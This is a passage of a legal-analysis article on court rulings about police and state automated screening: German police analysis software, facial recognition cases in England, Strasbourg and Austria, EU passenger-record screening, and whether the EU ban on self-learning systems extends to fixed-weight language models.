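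- Specific facts had to support a suspicion that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime, from a shorter list than the one in the statute.
- The circumstances of that case had to suggest that similar crimes would follow and would endanger life, limb or the security of the state.
- Officers had to explain in writing why these conditions were met and why the data they used were suitable.
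- They had to keep out information from telephone tapping, traffic data, long-term observation, undercover officers, informants, searches of computers from a distance, bugged homes and similarly serious intrusions.

These conditions tightened the practice that Hesse said its police already followed. They were still looser than the court's own standard, since police could start from a past crime without an identifiable danger of another. The court accepted this for a few months because the power mattered to police work and because the Hesse police had not used its most far-reaching possibilities. The court had given that restraint no weight when it assessed the law itself.

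### Too strict for the police, or too easy to satisfy?

One objection is that the standard is too demanding. To show an identifiable danger, police need some idea of who may do what, but analysis software is most useful when they do not yet know. Hesse had argued that police should need less evidence as the value of what is at stake rises, so that an initial suspicion of a serious crime would normally be enough. Haas had similarly argued in 2006 that profiling is useless if police must wait until a danger is present.

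The court has already partly answered this objection. In 2006, the majority agreed that profiling would usually come too late if police had to wait until harm was about to happen, so it required only that harm be sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future. An identifiable danger can exist earlier than that, before police can predict how events will unfold. A parliament can let police start even earlier if it limits the data and methods they use, but it cannot allow an unrestricted search for suspects whom nothing yet points to. The court accepts that some people planning serious crimes may escape detection as a result. In 2006 it said that the state could hardly achieve absolute security, and could not do so without abolishing freedom.

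The opposite objection is that a parliament can satisfy the judgment by redrafting its law. The judges explained how legislators could let police keep the software and even use it before any identifiable danger exists. To allow such early use, a statute has to exclude self-learning systems, limit the degree of automation and settle which data police may use, but it can leave many technical details to the authorities if they publish their rules. The constitution sets no fixed list of permissible datasets. The court left open whether a law that requires an identifiable danger must limit data and methods at all.

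Oversight is the largest gap in the limits the court set. The complainants wanted a judge to approve each analysis, or at least stronger powers for the data protection authority, and the Hamburg complainants wanted independent experts to test the software before and during its use. Hesse's data protection commissioner reported that police had consulted the authority several times in 2019 about general orders and had relied on those orders ever since. The commissioner had no power to order the police to stop processing data. The court ruled on none of these issues because it found the complaints about them insufficiently argued. The lawyer Fabian Teichmann, writing in the law journal HRRS (2026), proposes independent testing bodies, audits for bias, published code and, for criminal investigations, a judge's approval.

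Hesse had to change its software as well as its statute. The court held that data from bugged homes and remote computer searches must stay out of preventive analysis, and that data from other serious intrusions may enter only under strict conditions. If police have no practical means of enforcing these limits, they may not use the power at all. At the hearing, everyone who spoke on the point agreed that police were not labelling data in the case-management system by origin, and that the system did not allow it. GFF has since brought two further complaints, one about whether Hesse's new rules go far enough and one about Bavaria.

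## How have human-rights challenges to police facial recognition fared?

The German judges assessed everything the Hesse and Hamburg laws would allow and gave weight to the many uninvolved people whose data police could search. English judges reviewing live facial recognition have declined to do either. Campaigners have still won cases against police use of the technology. The English Court of Appeal in 2020 and the Austrian data protection authority in 2026 ruled against the police because the rules governing its use were inadequate, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the Russian police in 2023 because the use itself was unjustified. In April 2026 the High Court in London ruled for the police.

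In live facial recognition, a camera films passers-by, and software converts the measurements of each face into a set of numbers and compares these with the faces on a watchlist. If a comparison scores above a threshold, which the police can adjust, an officer looks at the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. A lower threshold misses fewer of the people the police are looking for but produces more false alarms. Retrospective facial recognition makes the same comparison later, using a stored photograph.

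### Why South Wales Police lost

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges complained about two deployments. On 21 December 2017, the police parked a marked van in a Cardiff shopping street from 8am to 4pm. Their watchlists had 919 entries, including more or less everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. On 27 March 2018, they pointed the cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition while Bridges protested outside. The only match was a woman who had made a false bomb report at the previous year's event, and the police took no action against her.

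The software immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match, so the police could not check whether it had ever scanned Bridges. They accepted for pragmatic reasons that it had.

The High Court dismissed the whole claim in 2019. A year later the Court of Appeal allowed three of the five grounds of appeal. The most important was quality of law. The second concerned the police's data protection impact assessment, which failed because of the first ground, since the police had written it assuming that they were complying with Article 8. The third concerned their duty to consider discrimination.

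Everyone accepted that the quality-of-law test requires more precise rules for more intrusive measures, so the court had to decide how intrusive live facial recognition was. It placed the technology between the DNA database in S. and Marper and the police records in Catt, where police had noted a peace campaigner's attendance at protests on an "extremism database". Live facial recognition was more intrusive than ordinary photography or CCTV because it was new, it processed the data of large numbers of people of no interest to the police, the law treats biometric data as sensitive, and the processing was automatic.

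The police's rules were too loose for a measure of that kind because they let individual officers decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. One police document listed suspects, people wanted on warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The first three categories are objective, but the last could cover anyone of interest to the police. On location, the police could cite only a statement that they had tried the system at all types of event, from concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas. The court observed that this described past practice and set no limit on future use.

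The judges held that a police force's own policy can count as "law" for this purpose if the force publishes it, and they did not ask for an Act of Parliament. They declined to draft a policy themselves, but they called the immediate deletion of unmatched faces crucial and wanted the rules to require it, not just describe it.

The Court of Appeal also refused to consider how the police might use the system later. Bridges's barrister, Dan Squires, asked the judges to imagine it connected to the country's CCTV network, so that police could follow a person from town to town. He relied on a dissenting Supreme Court judge, Lord Kerr, who had said that the legality of a power depends on its "potential reach" and not on its actual use. That is very close to the rule the German court adopted in 2023. The Court of Appeal ruled only on the particular interference in front of it and left other uses to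 later cases. This approach spares judges from ruling on technology that hasn't been built, but someone has to bring a new case each time the police extend the system.

### Why the proportionality argument failed

Bridges accepted that the police had an important aim and that the measure was connected to it, and he did not argue on appeal that a less intrusive one would have served, so only fair balance remained in dispute. The High Court had found that the police used the technology openly, for a limited time and in a small area, to look for particular people, and that they arrested nobody by mistake. A computer processed Bridges's face and discarded the result before any human saw it. On appeal, he had to show that the High Court's assessment was wrong.

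Squires first argued that a court should count the benefits the police expected from a deployment as well as its actual results. The judges thought this might well be correct, but pointed out that it helped the police. His main argument was that the High Court, which had weighed the benefits against the effect on Bridges alone, should have considered the effect on everyone who walked past the cameras.

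The court gave two answers. The first was that Bridges had complained about the police using the technology on him on two occasions and possibly doing so again, whereas it may well be right to weigh the effect on everyone when someone challenges a general measure, such as a policy or a statute. The second, broader answer was that the effect on each of the other passers-by was as negligible as the effect on Bridges. Weighing was not a matter of "simple multiplication", so a negligible effect "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected".

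The two answers are hard to reconcile. If negligible effects never add up, then weighing everyone's interests under a general measure gives the same result as weighing one person's. The first answer then helps future claimants only if some of the people affected suffer more than a passing scan, for instance because the software mistakes them for someone else, or because they stay away from a demonstration that has cameras. Bridges had not been misidentified. The appeal did not cover the effect on demonstrations because he had dropped his claim that the cameras interfered with freedom of expression and assembly, even though one of the two deployments took place beside a protest.

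There is a reasonable case for refusing to add up small effects, much like the one Justice Haas made in Germany. If trivial burdens accumulated, ticket barriers or speed cameras could become disproportionate merely because many people pass them. But the court did add up the benefits, weighing the whole community's interest in catching offenders against one passer-by's interest in data that disappear within moments. Almost any measure that affects people only slightly will pass such a test, however many people it affects. The German approach avoids this by counting the people affected, then giving the interference less weight if the system deletes their data at once.

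Since the result did not depend on this part of the judgment, a later court has some room to depart from it.

### Moscow: the use itself was unjustified

*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a man the police were looking for. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests, as the figure's banner said. Police who monitored the internet for extremism found photographs and a video of Glukhin on Telegram, a messaging service. They identified him within two days, although nothing in the pictures gave his name, and arrested him at an underground station a week after the protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283). Russian law lets a person demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities unless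 they use a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the judge decided that the cardboard figure was one.

Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. He said officers had told him that the cameras found him. The Russian government did not deny using the technology, even when the European Court of Human Rights asked, and it relied on a decree that provided for cameras able to identify people in the underground. As there was no other explanation for how quickly the police had identified him, the court accepted that they had used facial recognition twice to find him, first on the Telegram pictures and then live.

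The judges had "strong doubts" about the quality of the law. It allowed the processing of biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which seemed to cover any court case, and it did not limit the situations in which police could use facial recognition or the people they could target. But as in S. and Marper, the judges did not decide the case on that point and went on to ask whether the measure was necessary in a democratic society.

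In Glukhin v. Russia (2023), the European Court of Human Rights weighed the intrusiveness of facial recognition against the seriousness of the offence. It found the technology "particularly intrusive" and required a high level of justification for using it, with the highest level for live use. The data also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, which the ECHR protects more strongly. His offence was so minor that Russian law did not class it as criminal, and he had blocked nobody, damaged nothing and put no one in danger. The Court also found that using facial recognition to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could discourage other people from protesting. All seven judges held that its use met no pressing social need and violated Article 8, the right to respect for private life. They found a separate violation of freedom of expression because of the arrest and conviction.

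The ruling is firm but narrow. The judges expressly declined to decide whether facial recognition could be justified in general, and they accepted that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification. They quoted a stricter recommendation from a 2020 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, that police use existing recordings of an assembly only to identify participants suspected of serious crimes. The court did not adopt that rule, though a police force that followed it would not have pursued Glukhin.

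Russia had left the ECHR system and stopped answering the court's letters by the time of the judgment, so the €9,800 damages award probably did Glukhin little good.

Glukhin and Bridges are in tension over how much justification live facial recognition needs, though they do not directly contradict each other. The cameras must have scanned many other passengers to find Glukhin, but the Strasbourg judges weighed only what the police did to him. If the technology needs the highest level of justification, a court should at least ask which crimes are serious enough to warrant it. Four years before Glukhin, the High Court had found the Cardiff deployments proportionate, although the watchlists included people suspected of any offence, however minor.

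### London: a rewritten policy survives

Shaun Thompson is a community worker who tries to keep young Londoners out of gangs. On 23 February 2024 he walked past police cameras near London Bridge, and facial recognition software mistook him for his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. They let him go after he showed them a picture of his passport on his phone.

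Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued the Metropolitan Police. Carlo had stayed away from a protest at the King's coronation because of the cameras. The two originally argued, much as Bridges had, that the force's policy did not sufficiently limit whom the police could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. The police asked for time to review the policy and replaced it in September 2024. Thompson and Carlo then withdrew the original claim in return for a settlement that included a payment to Thompson, and challenged the new policy instead.

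The High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition on 21 April 2026, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The claimants relied on Article 8 and on the rights to freedom of expression and assembly, but they argued only about quality of law and told the court that they raised no issue of proportionality.

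The new policy allows police to use live facial recognition at a "hotspot" for crime or missing persons, to protect an event or critical infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted or vulnerable person will be at a certain place. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for that part of London. For each of these uses, the policy lists who may go on the watchlist. An authorising officer must refuse a deployment if it would be disproportionate or if a less intrusive method could achieve its aim.

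The claimants' main objection was that the people on a watchlist need have no connection to the hotspot. Police could look in north-east London for someone who lived and offended in the south-west. The judges replied that there was a partial connection, because many of the people on a hotspot watchlist must be suspected of the type of crime that makes the place a hotspot. The police's barrister accepted that there was no such connection for serious criminals, people wanted by the courts and certain supervised offenders. The judges did not think this mattered, because if the cameras are going to scan passers-by anyway, adding names to the watchlist intrudes no further on innocent people.

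That last step is doubtful given the evidence the judges themselves described. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the software at the threshold the police then used. It wrongly matched about one innocent face in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the watchlist, and about one in 6,000 with 10,000 people. The police have since raised the threshold, and errors in actual use are rare, with 12 false alerts between January and early October 2025. But a longer list still gives the software more people to confuse a passer-by with, as it confused Thompson with his brother. The average London list had 15,537 people, while South Wales Police had used lists of 400 to 800.

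The judges treated arbitrariness as the test. A broad power can still have the quality of law if its use depends on rules and not on an officer's whim. The claimants' argument that hotspots and the routes into them covered most of London therefore failed, and the judges refused to admit the expert evidence offered for it. They saw no inherent link between the size of the area and the lawfulness of the policy. They quoted Lord Sumption's statement in an earlier case that judges can settle how much discretion is too much only by testing for proportionality, which is a question of degree. The claimants' strongest complaints were about the number of places, names and innocent people involved, but they had brought these as a challenge to the quality of law, which does not deal with degree.

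The judgment does not record why the claimants left out proportionality. Bridges was an obvious obstacle, and Squires, who had lost the proportionality argument in that case, also represented these claimants. But they were challenging a policy, and the Court of Appeal had left the question open for general measures of that kind.

Bridges also affected the ruling on quality of law. Holgate and Farbey took into account its finding that the effect on an unmatched passer-by was negligible and did not grow with the number of people scanned, then applied the principle that less intrusive measures need less precise rules. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's statutory equality body, asked them to reconsider how intrusive the technology was. In the eight months after the new policy took effect, police had deployed it 130 times and scanned about 1.7 million people. The judges found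 no significant change since Bridges, and added that the police had no interest in the people they scanned unless the software matched them. They declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those the police had recently installed in Croydon, or a link to CCTV, and did not mention Glukhin.

Carlo called the judgment disappointing and said that she and Thompson planned to appeal (Local Government Lawyer, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*). Big Brother Watch was raising money for the appeal nine days after the ruling (*Facial recognition fight is NOT over*, 2026).

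### Vienna: police rules are not enough

Austria requires more than a police policy for facial recognition. In *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* (July 2026), epicenter.works, the digital rights group that brought the complaint, reports that police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna in March 2023 and later compared the picture with a database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped because he had done nothing wrong. He learned about the facial recognition only when he asked to see his data.

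The police relied on a section of the Security Police Act that lets them compare identification data. Parliament wrote it for fingerprint records, and it does not mention facial recognition. The group argued that EU rules on data protection in policing require a law that sets out the purposes of such processing, the data it covers, and safeguards such as a right to human intervention. The police replied that they had internal safeguards. By the group's account, the authority agreed with the complaint on both points and held that the safeguards must be in the law itself.

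The decision therefore depended on legal basis, as in Bridges, but under EU data protection law. The group says the Austrian police need legislation, whereas a published force policy can satisfy an English court. It concludes that every facial comparison since 2020 that relied only on this section was unlawful. That is the group's interpretation of a decision about one man, although the reasoning seems to apply to the other comparisons too.

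### What is a win worth?

| Case | Decided by | What the police did | Deciding issue | What the police must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Court of Appeal, 2020 | Scanned passers-by in Cardiff | Quality of law | Write clear rules on watchlists and locations |
| Glukhin | European Court of Human Rights, 2023 | Identified and tracked down a peaceful protester | Proportionality | Stop using the technology for this purpose |
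| Thompson and Carlo | Holgate and Farbey, 2026 | Scanned passers-by in London | Quality of law | Nothing |
| Austrian complaint | Data protection authority, 2026, as reported by epicenter.works | Compared a protest photograph with a police database | Legal basis | Obtain a specific law with safeguards |

Better rules can cure a defect in quality of law. The Metropolitan Police rewrote theirs before losing in court: they took six months to review and replace their policy, settled the claim against the old one, and then won on the new one. Better drafting would not have helped Russia. Even if its parliament had provided a proper legal basis by passing a clear, detailed statute authorising live facial recognition to catch people who protest alone with a cardboard figure and no permission, the interference would still have been disproportionate.

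The difference is less sharp if judges find a law disproportionate because it contains too few limits, as the German court did. Parliament can also respond to that by redrafting, but the new law has to narrow the power or raise the threshold for using it. After Bridges, a police force could in principle keep scanning as many people as before in the same places once it had written down its criteria.

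Written criteria are still useful because they give later claimants a standard against which to test a particular deployment. The London policy requires officers to consider how many people a deployment affects, since the more it affects, the less likely it is to be proportionate. Holgate and Farbey cited that provision as a safeguard, although the Court of Appeal had refused to apply the same reasoning in Bridges.

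Critics think a case about the wording of a policy misses the main issue, which is whether police should scan millions of innocent people to find a few thousand suspects. Thompson has described facial recognition as "stop and search on steroids", and Big Brother Watch wants strict limits on police use. The Equality and Human Rights Commission told the High Court that the technology enabled mass surveillance and risked deterring protest.

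The judges said it was not for them to decide how London should be policed, because judicial review deals with law, and Parliament and the common law have left such decisions to the police. They also said that nobody had asked them to consider whether long, loosely targeted watchlists were an effective style of policing, and that this was not in itself a question for a court.

That answer is sound for the claim the judges had to decide, but it would not have been enough if the claimants had argued proportionality. A court would then have had to assess for itself what the deployments achieved and whether that justified the intrusion, even if it gave the police some latitude. The type of offence would also have mattered, since the London policy allows police to look for people suspected of theft as well as terrorism.

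Thompson would have been a better claimant for that argument than Bridges, because the police stopped him, doubted their own match and threatened him with arrest. A court could not easily call that negligible. But his complaint about the incident ended in the settlement, and the court ruled only on a challenge to the text of a policy.

The finding that the effect is negligible may also be hard to extend to newer uses. In November 2026, the Metropolitan Police began a six-month trial that gives 100 officers facial recognition on their mobile devices to identify people on the spot (Privacy International, 2026). An officer who does this chooses whom to identify, which the judges said the cameras do not do.

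## What has the EU Court of Justice said about automated screening?

The EU Court of Justice takes the screening of whole populations much more seriously than the English judges, who treated a face scan that finds no match as a negligible interference, however many people are scanned. The Court has still allowed a good deal of such screening. Its main ruling, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), concerns software that searches airline bookings for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Court upheld the Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016, the EU law that provides for this screening, but read it so narrowly that states may do far less than the text suggests. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria.

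The case began when a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. National courts cannot annul EU legislation, so the Belgian Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive was valid. The relevant parts of the EU Charter were Article 7 on private life, Article 8 on personal data and the proportionality test in Article 52(1).

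### How the screening works

A passenger name record is the file an airline keeps on a booking. It lists names, travel dates, the itinerary, contact and payment details, baggage, and the other people on the same reservation. Airlines must send these records to a national passenger information unit for every flight between the EU and a non-EU country. Member states may extend the system to flights within the EU.

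The unit assesses every passenger before the flight arrives or leaves. Software compares each passenger's record with databases, such as lists of wanted people, or with criteria the unit has set in advance to pick out people the police do not yet know about. If the software finds a match, a member of staff examines it and decides whether to pass it to the police or another authority. The unit keeps all records for five years, and the police can ask for them later. It masks the identifying details after six months.

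The Court called this an "undeniably serious" interference because the surveillance was "continuous, untargeted and systematic". One item in a booking may reveal little, but the whole record can reveal a person's relationships, finances, diet or health. Anyone who flies more than once every five years stays in the system indefinitely. As in S. and Marper, the interference did not depend on whether an authority later used the data.

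### Five wrong matches out of six

The Court took its error figures from a European Commission review of the directive. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that the software had been wrong about "at least five out of six individuals identified". The figure covers both the database comparisons and the criteria. It is the share of matches that were wrong, so the share of all passengers wrongly flagged must be much smaller.

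These errors made the interference more serious, since an official had to study the records of each person the software wrongly matched. They also raised the question of whether the system was suitable. The Court held that it was, because the screening had already identified some passengers who presented a risk, though it did not say how many. It added that suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly.

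This is still a lenient approach to suitability, although the Court at least had results to look at, unlike the judges in the SyRI case. The figures do not show what happened to the remaining one in six. A match counted as correct if the reviewer thought the person deserved further attention, which falls far short of an arrest or a conviction. In S. and Marper, the Strasbourg judges had criticised British DNA statistics for a similar gap.

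The human check did have some effect, since reviewers rejected five in six of the software's matches.

### Narrowing the directive instead of annulling it

In 2014 the Court annulled an EU directive that made telecoms companies store data about all their customers. This time it relied on the principle that when the wording of EU legislation can be read in more than one way, judges should prefer the reading that keeps it valid. It then went through the directive under review provision by provision, asking what the Charter would allow as strictly necessary.

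| Subject | What the text appears to allow | What the Court allows |
|---|---|---|
| "General remarks" in a booking | Any comment the airline has recorded | Only the listed details about unaccompanied children |
| Databases for comparison | Any "relevant" database | Only databases of wanted people or objects, or those under alert |
| Crimes covered | Terrorism, and listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Only terrorism and genuinely serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel |
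| Flights within the EU | All of them, if a state so chooses | All of them only during a real terrorist threat and for a limited time, otherwise selected routes or airports |
| Storage | Five years for every passenger | Six months for every passenger, and longer only if there are objective signs of risk |
| Later police requests | Outside approval only after six months | Prior approval by a court or independent body, except in urgent cases |

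The Court did not require states to limit screening on flights into and out of the EU to passengers already under suspicion. It reasoned that screening is meant to find people nobody suspects yet, and that exempting a group or a region would show criminals how to avoid the check. This is a large concession because it allows permanent screening of everyone who crosses the EU's external border by air.

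In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court also largely merged two questions that Strasbourg and the British courts keep apart. It said that whether the directive defined the interference clearly enough was mostly the same question as whether the interference was proportionate, because a proportionate law must contain clear and precise rules. Much of the ruling concerns vague wording, which the Court therefore treated as a matter of proportionality.

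*Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* (Irion, 2022) describes the result as a repair, while Thönnes uses the stronger title *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. The civil rights network EDRi regretted that the directive had survived (*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, 2022).

The Court insists on clear rules so that people can protect themselves against abuse, yet its narrower reading leaves the vague phrases "relevant databases" and "general remarks" in the directive. The clearer rules appear only in a long judgment, and each member state has to bring its own law and practice into line with it. The narrower reading does bind every member state, whereas the Hesse police offered only a practice of their own, which they could have dropped at any time.

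### What the criteria and the reviewer must do

The criteria must single out people whom officials could reasonably suspect of the crimes covered. They must consider circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt. They may not rely on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health, and even a neutrally worded criterion is unlawful if it puts people with one of those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. The unit can use patterns in how people prepare for and make their journeys if experience links those patterns to crime. It must review the criteria regularly and use what it learns to reduce false matches.

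A member of staff must then check every match. States have to give these reviewers objective criteria, so that two reviewers would treat the same record the same way. If the reviewer finds nothing that amounts to a reasonable suspicion, or has reason to think the result is discriminatory, the unit may not pass the match on. The unit must document the process. The police may not take a decision that seriously affects someone on the basis of the software alone, and they must give priority to the reviewer when the reviewer and the software disagree.

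The Court addressed the secrecy problem seen in SyRI by requiring different amounts of disclosure at different stages. While the police are dealing with a case, they may withhold the criteria from the passenger, but they must make sure the passenger can understand how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to sue. Once the case reaches a court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them, and so must the passenger, except where state security is at stake. The unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria throughout. These requirements could plausibly serve as the safeguards that the Hague court left unspecified.

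However, the Court set no accuracy target and did not say how long a reviewer should spend on a match. It required only that states provide enough staff and equipment.

### Telecoms data

The Court had set stricter limits two years earlier in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French intelligence law. The authorities could require telecoms and internet companies to run automated analysis on their customers' traffic and location data to look for connections that might indicate a terrorist threat. The analysis did not name anyone at first, but the Court held that the data were still personal data because the authorities could identify people later if the software found something.

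Under that ruling, a state may order automated analysis of everyone's telecoms data only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A court or an independent body with binding powers of decision must be able to review the order. The models and criteria must be specific and reliable, and may not be based on sensitive data alone. A person must re-examine any positive result before the authorities act against someone.

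Airline screening, by contrast, can run permanently and can target serious crime as well as terrorism. The rules probably differ because traffic and location data cover most of a person's daily life, whereas the Court stressed that booking data concern mainly air travel. Governments have an obvious interest in applying the looser rule to communications. *On the data protection requirements set out in the CJEU judgment* (2021), by the German Bundestag's research staff, considers whether the limit on communications data also prevents permanent automated analysis aimed at ordinary offences, such as child pornography. The formal ruling mentions only threats to national security.

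A second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling (2024) was more permissive. It concerned a French authority that matches internet addresses with names to pursue illegal file-sharing, which is not serious crime. The Court allowed this on several conditions, including that an independent body regularly check whether the system reliably detects offences.

More recent cases have not changed the rules on automated analysis. In 2022 the EU's data protection supervisor ordered Europol, the EU police agency, to sort or delete a large store of personal data, and a few months later the EU legislature changed the law to let Europol keep using data it had already collected. The supervisor sued, but in November 2026 the Court rejected the claim because the change did not directly affect the supervisor's own legal position. Alexandersson (2026) points out in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* that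 the judges did not decide whether Europol's use of the data respects fundamental rights.

A pending case on Belgium's data retention law may matter more. It concerns which data companies must keep, but a ruling that allows broad retention would give the authorities more data to analyse. Advocate General Szpunar gave the Court a non-binding opinion on 3 September 2026. Berthélémy and Lund (2026) say in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet* that the opinion opens the way to mass retention. They say the Belgian law is "targeted" in name only, because its geographical criteria cover almost the whole country. Berthélémy works for EDRi, and one of EDRi's members is a claimant in the case.

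Passenger screening continues to expand. According to *New EU passenger data rules for Iceland and Switzerland* (Nandkeolyar, 2026), new arrangements for sharing passenger data with the two countries took effect on 1 December 2026.

### Slovakia's eKasa ruling

Slovakia's Constitutional Court made similar demands in a tax case. Slovak law required businesses to send every receipt, in full and in real time, to a central database called eKasa. The tax authority then combined the receipts with other data to work out which businesses were most likely to be breaking the rules. Husovec's *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making* describes the software as an unidentified system. Thirty-three members of parliament brought the challenge, and the judgment appeared in the official gazette in December 2021 as *Nález Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky*.

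The court ruled that using receipts for risk profiling and collecting a unique identifier for the buyer violated the principle of legality and the rights to privacy and data protection. Tax data about companies can concern people's private lives because many Slovak businesses are sole traders and a buyer's identifier can connect purchases to a person.

The judges wanted people to know that an automated assessment exists and how it affects them, and to have a way of contesting it. They also wanted independent supervision of the whole system, before and after the authority starts using it. An individual remedy does little for a trader who never learns of a high risk score, and one trader's file rarely shows that a model is wrong about a whole type of business.

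The ruling concerned the quality of the law more than fair balance. The court objected to missing rules and safeguards but did not hold that tax authorities may never profile taxpayers. Jancat (2025) notes that the Slovak tax authority also has a machine-learning tool, AIS-R, which estimates the risk of VAT fraud.

### Does the ban on self-learning systems cover today's models?

The Court discussed artificial intelligence in two paragraphs of *Ligue des droits humains*. It said that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria excludes self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger. A reviewer could then not check the match properly, and the passenger could not effectively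 challenge it in court, for instance as discriminatory, which would undermine the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter.

These two paragraphs lead to different conclusions about general-purpose models such as the large language models behind chatbots. A developer trains the model and then usually fixes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A passenger information unit could give such a model a booking record and ask whether the traveller needs further examination. The model would not learn from its answer, but nobody could say exactly how it had reached that answer.

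On the permissive reading, the exclusion does not cover a model with fixed weights. The Court described systems that change their own criteria without human review, which a fixed model cannot do, and the unit can test each new version before using it. The judgment uses the term "machine learning" only as a label for such systems, so a program that learned its criteria once, under supervision, and then stayed the same would be acceptable. This reading follows the wording closely, and it is practical because officials can test a fixed model on past records.

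The restrictive reading rests on the Court's reasons. If the problem is that nobody can retrace how the system produced a match, it doesn't matter when the weights last changed. It is also unclear whether a general-purpose model has pre-determined criteria at all. The unit can write the instructions in advance, but the model determines in each case which details matter and how much, and it may do so differently if run twice on the same case. If it keeps notes from earlier cases, its approach can also change while its weights stay fixed. Thönnes reads the passage as aimed at the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria, which would cover the training stage as well.

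A supporter of the permissive reading could argue that these models, unlike older machine-learning systems, can produce explanations in ordinary language. A reviewer could then check each stated reason against the booking. But the model generates the explanation in much the same way as the answer, so a sensible explanation does not prove that those reasons produced the match. For example, the explanation could list late payment and an unusual route when the match actually depended on nationality.

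The text favours the permissive reading, but this may not matter much for airline screening, because the other conditions would still be obstacles. The unit must set specific criteria, show them to its data protection officer and produce them in court. It may compare bookings only with databases of wanted people and objects. The Court rejected open-ended data mining because it could produce a detailed profile of someone merely because they took a flight. A model that draws on everything in its training data is hard to reconcile with these conditions.

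Outside airline screening, the exclusion has less force because it rests on one word in one directive, which legislators could leave out of future directives. The argument from Article 47 would still apply, since it comes from the Charter, but it supports requiring reviewable decisions more than banning a type of software. Even for passenger data, Verfassungsblog (2023) called the exact scope of the prohibition "debatable" but treated the need for meaningful human intervention as settled. Germany's Constitutional Court applies a sliding scale and allows police to use self-learning systems under special safeguards. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, considers the constitutional limits on AI in police analysis largely unresolved.

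Some uses would probably be lawful on either reading. For example, staff could ask a model to suggest criteria from past cases, reject any that are discriminatory or make no sense, and write the rest as fixed rules for ordinary software to apply. The unit could then explain every match, although it would lose much of the appeal of a general-purpose model.

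## What evidence have courts required, and from whom?

An authority that applies fixed rules can show a judge why its software flagged someone. In several of the cases so far, the authority could not or would not show this, and much then depended on which side had to supply the missing evidence. Two rulings deal directly with access to a system's workings. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a private credit scorer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), and Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) considered BOSCO, government software that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills, in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025).

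| Case | Ground | What someone had to show | Who | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. and Marper, 2008 | Proportionality | That police needed to keep unconvicted people's DNA | UK government | Judges accepted some benefit but ruled against indefinite storage |
| SyRI, 2020 | Proportionality | How the risk model worked and whether anyone had validated it | Dutch state | The state lost |
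| Bridges, 2020 | Statutory equality duty | That the police had checked the software for bias | South Wales Police | The police lost on this ground |
| Hesse and Hamburg, 2023 | Proportionality | Limits on the analysis, in a statute or published rules | The two states | Judges disregarded unwritten police practice, and the states lost |
| Glukhin, 2023 | Proportionality | That the police had used facial recognition at all | Glukhin | Judges inferred it |
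| Dun & Bradstreet Austria, 2025 | Data protection | How a credit score came about | The company | It must explain, and show any trade secrets to a court or regulator |
| BOSCO, 2025 | Access to public information | A good reason to keep source code secret | Spanish government | Judges ruled for disclosure |
| Thompson and Carlo, 2026 | Quality of law | That the policy let officers place cameras arbitrarily | The claimants | Judges refused their expert evidence, and the police won |

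### Did the police have to look for bias?

The fullest dispute about evidence arose in Bridges, under an equality statute, not the proportionality test. The Equality Act 2010 requires British public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, among other aims. The duty grew out of an inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, which reported in 1999 and found institutional racism in the police.

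The public sector equality duty governs how an authority makes a decision rather than what it decides. The authority must consider a policy's effect on different groups before adopting it and for as long as it lasts. If the authority lacks the relevant information, it must obtain it, and it cannot delegate the duty. A court can therefore find a breach without finding that anyone suffered discrimination.

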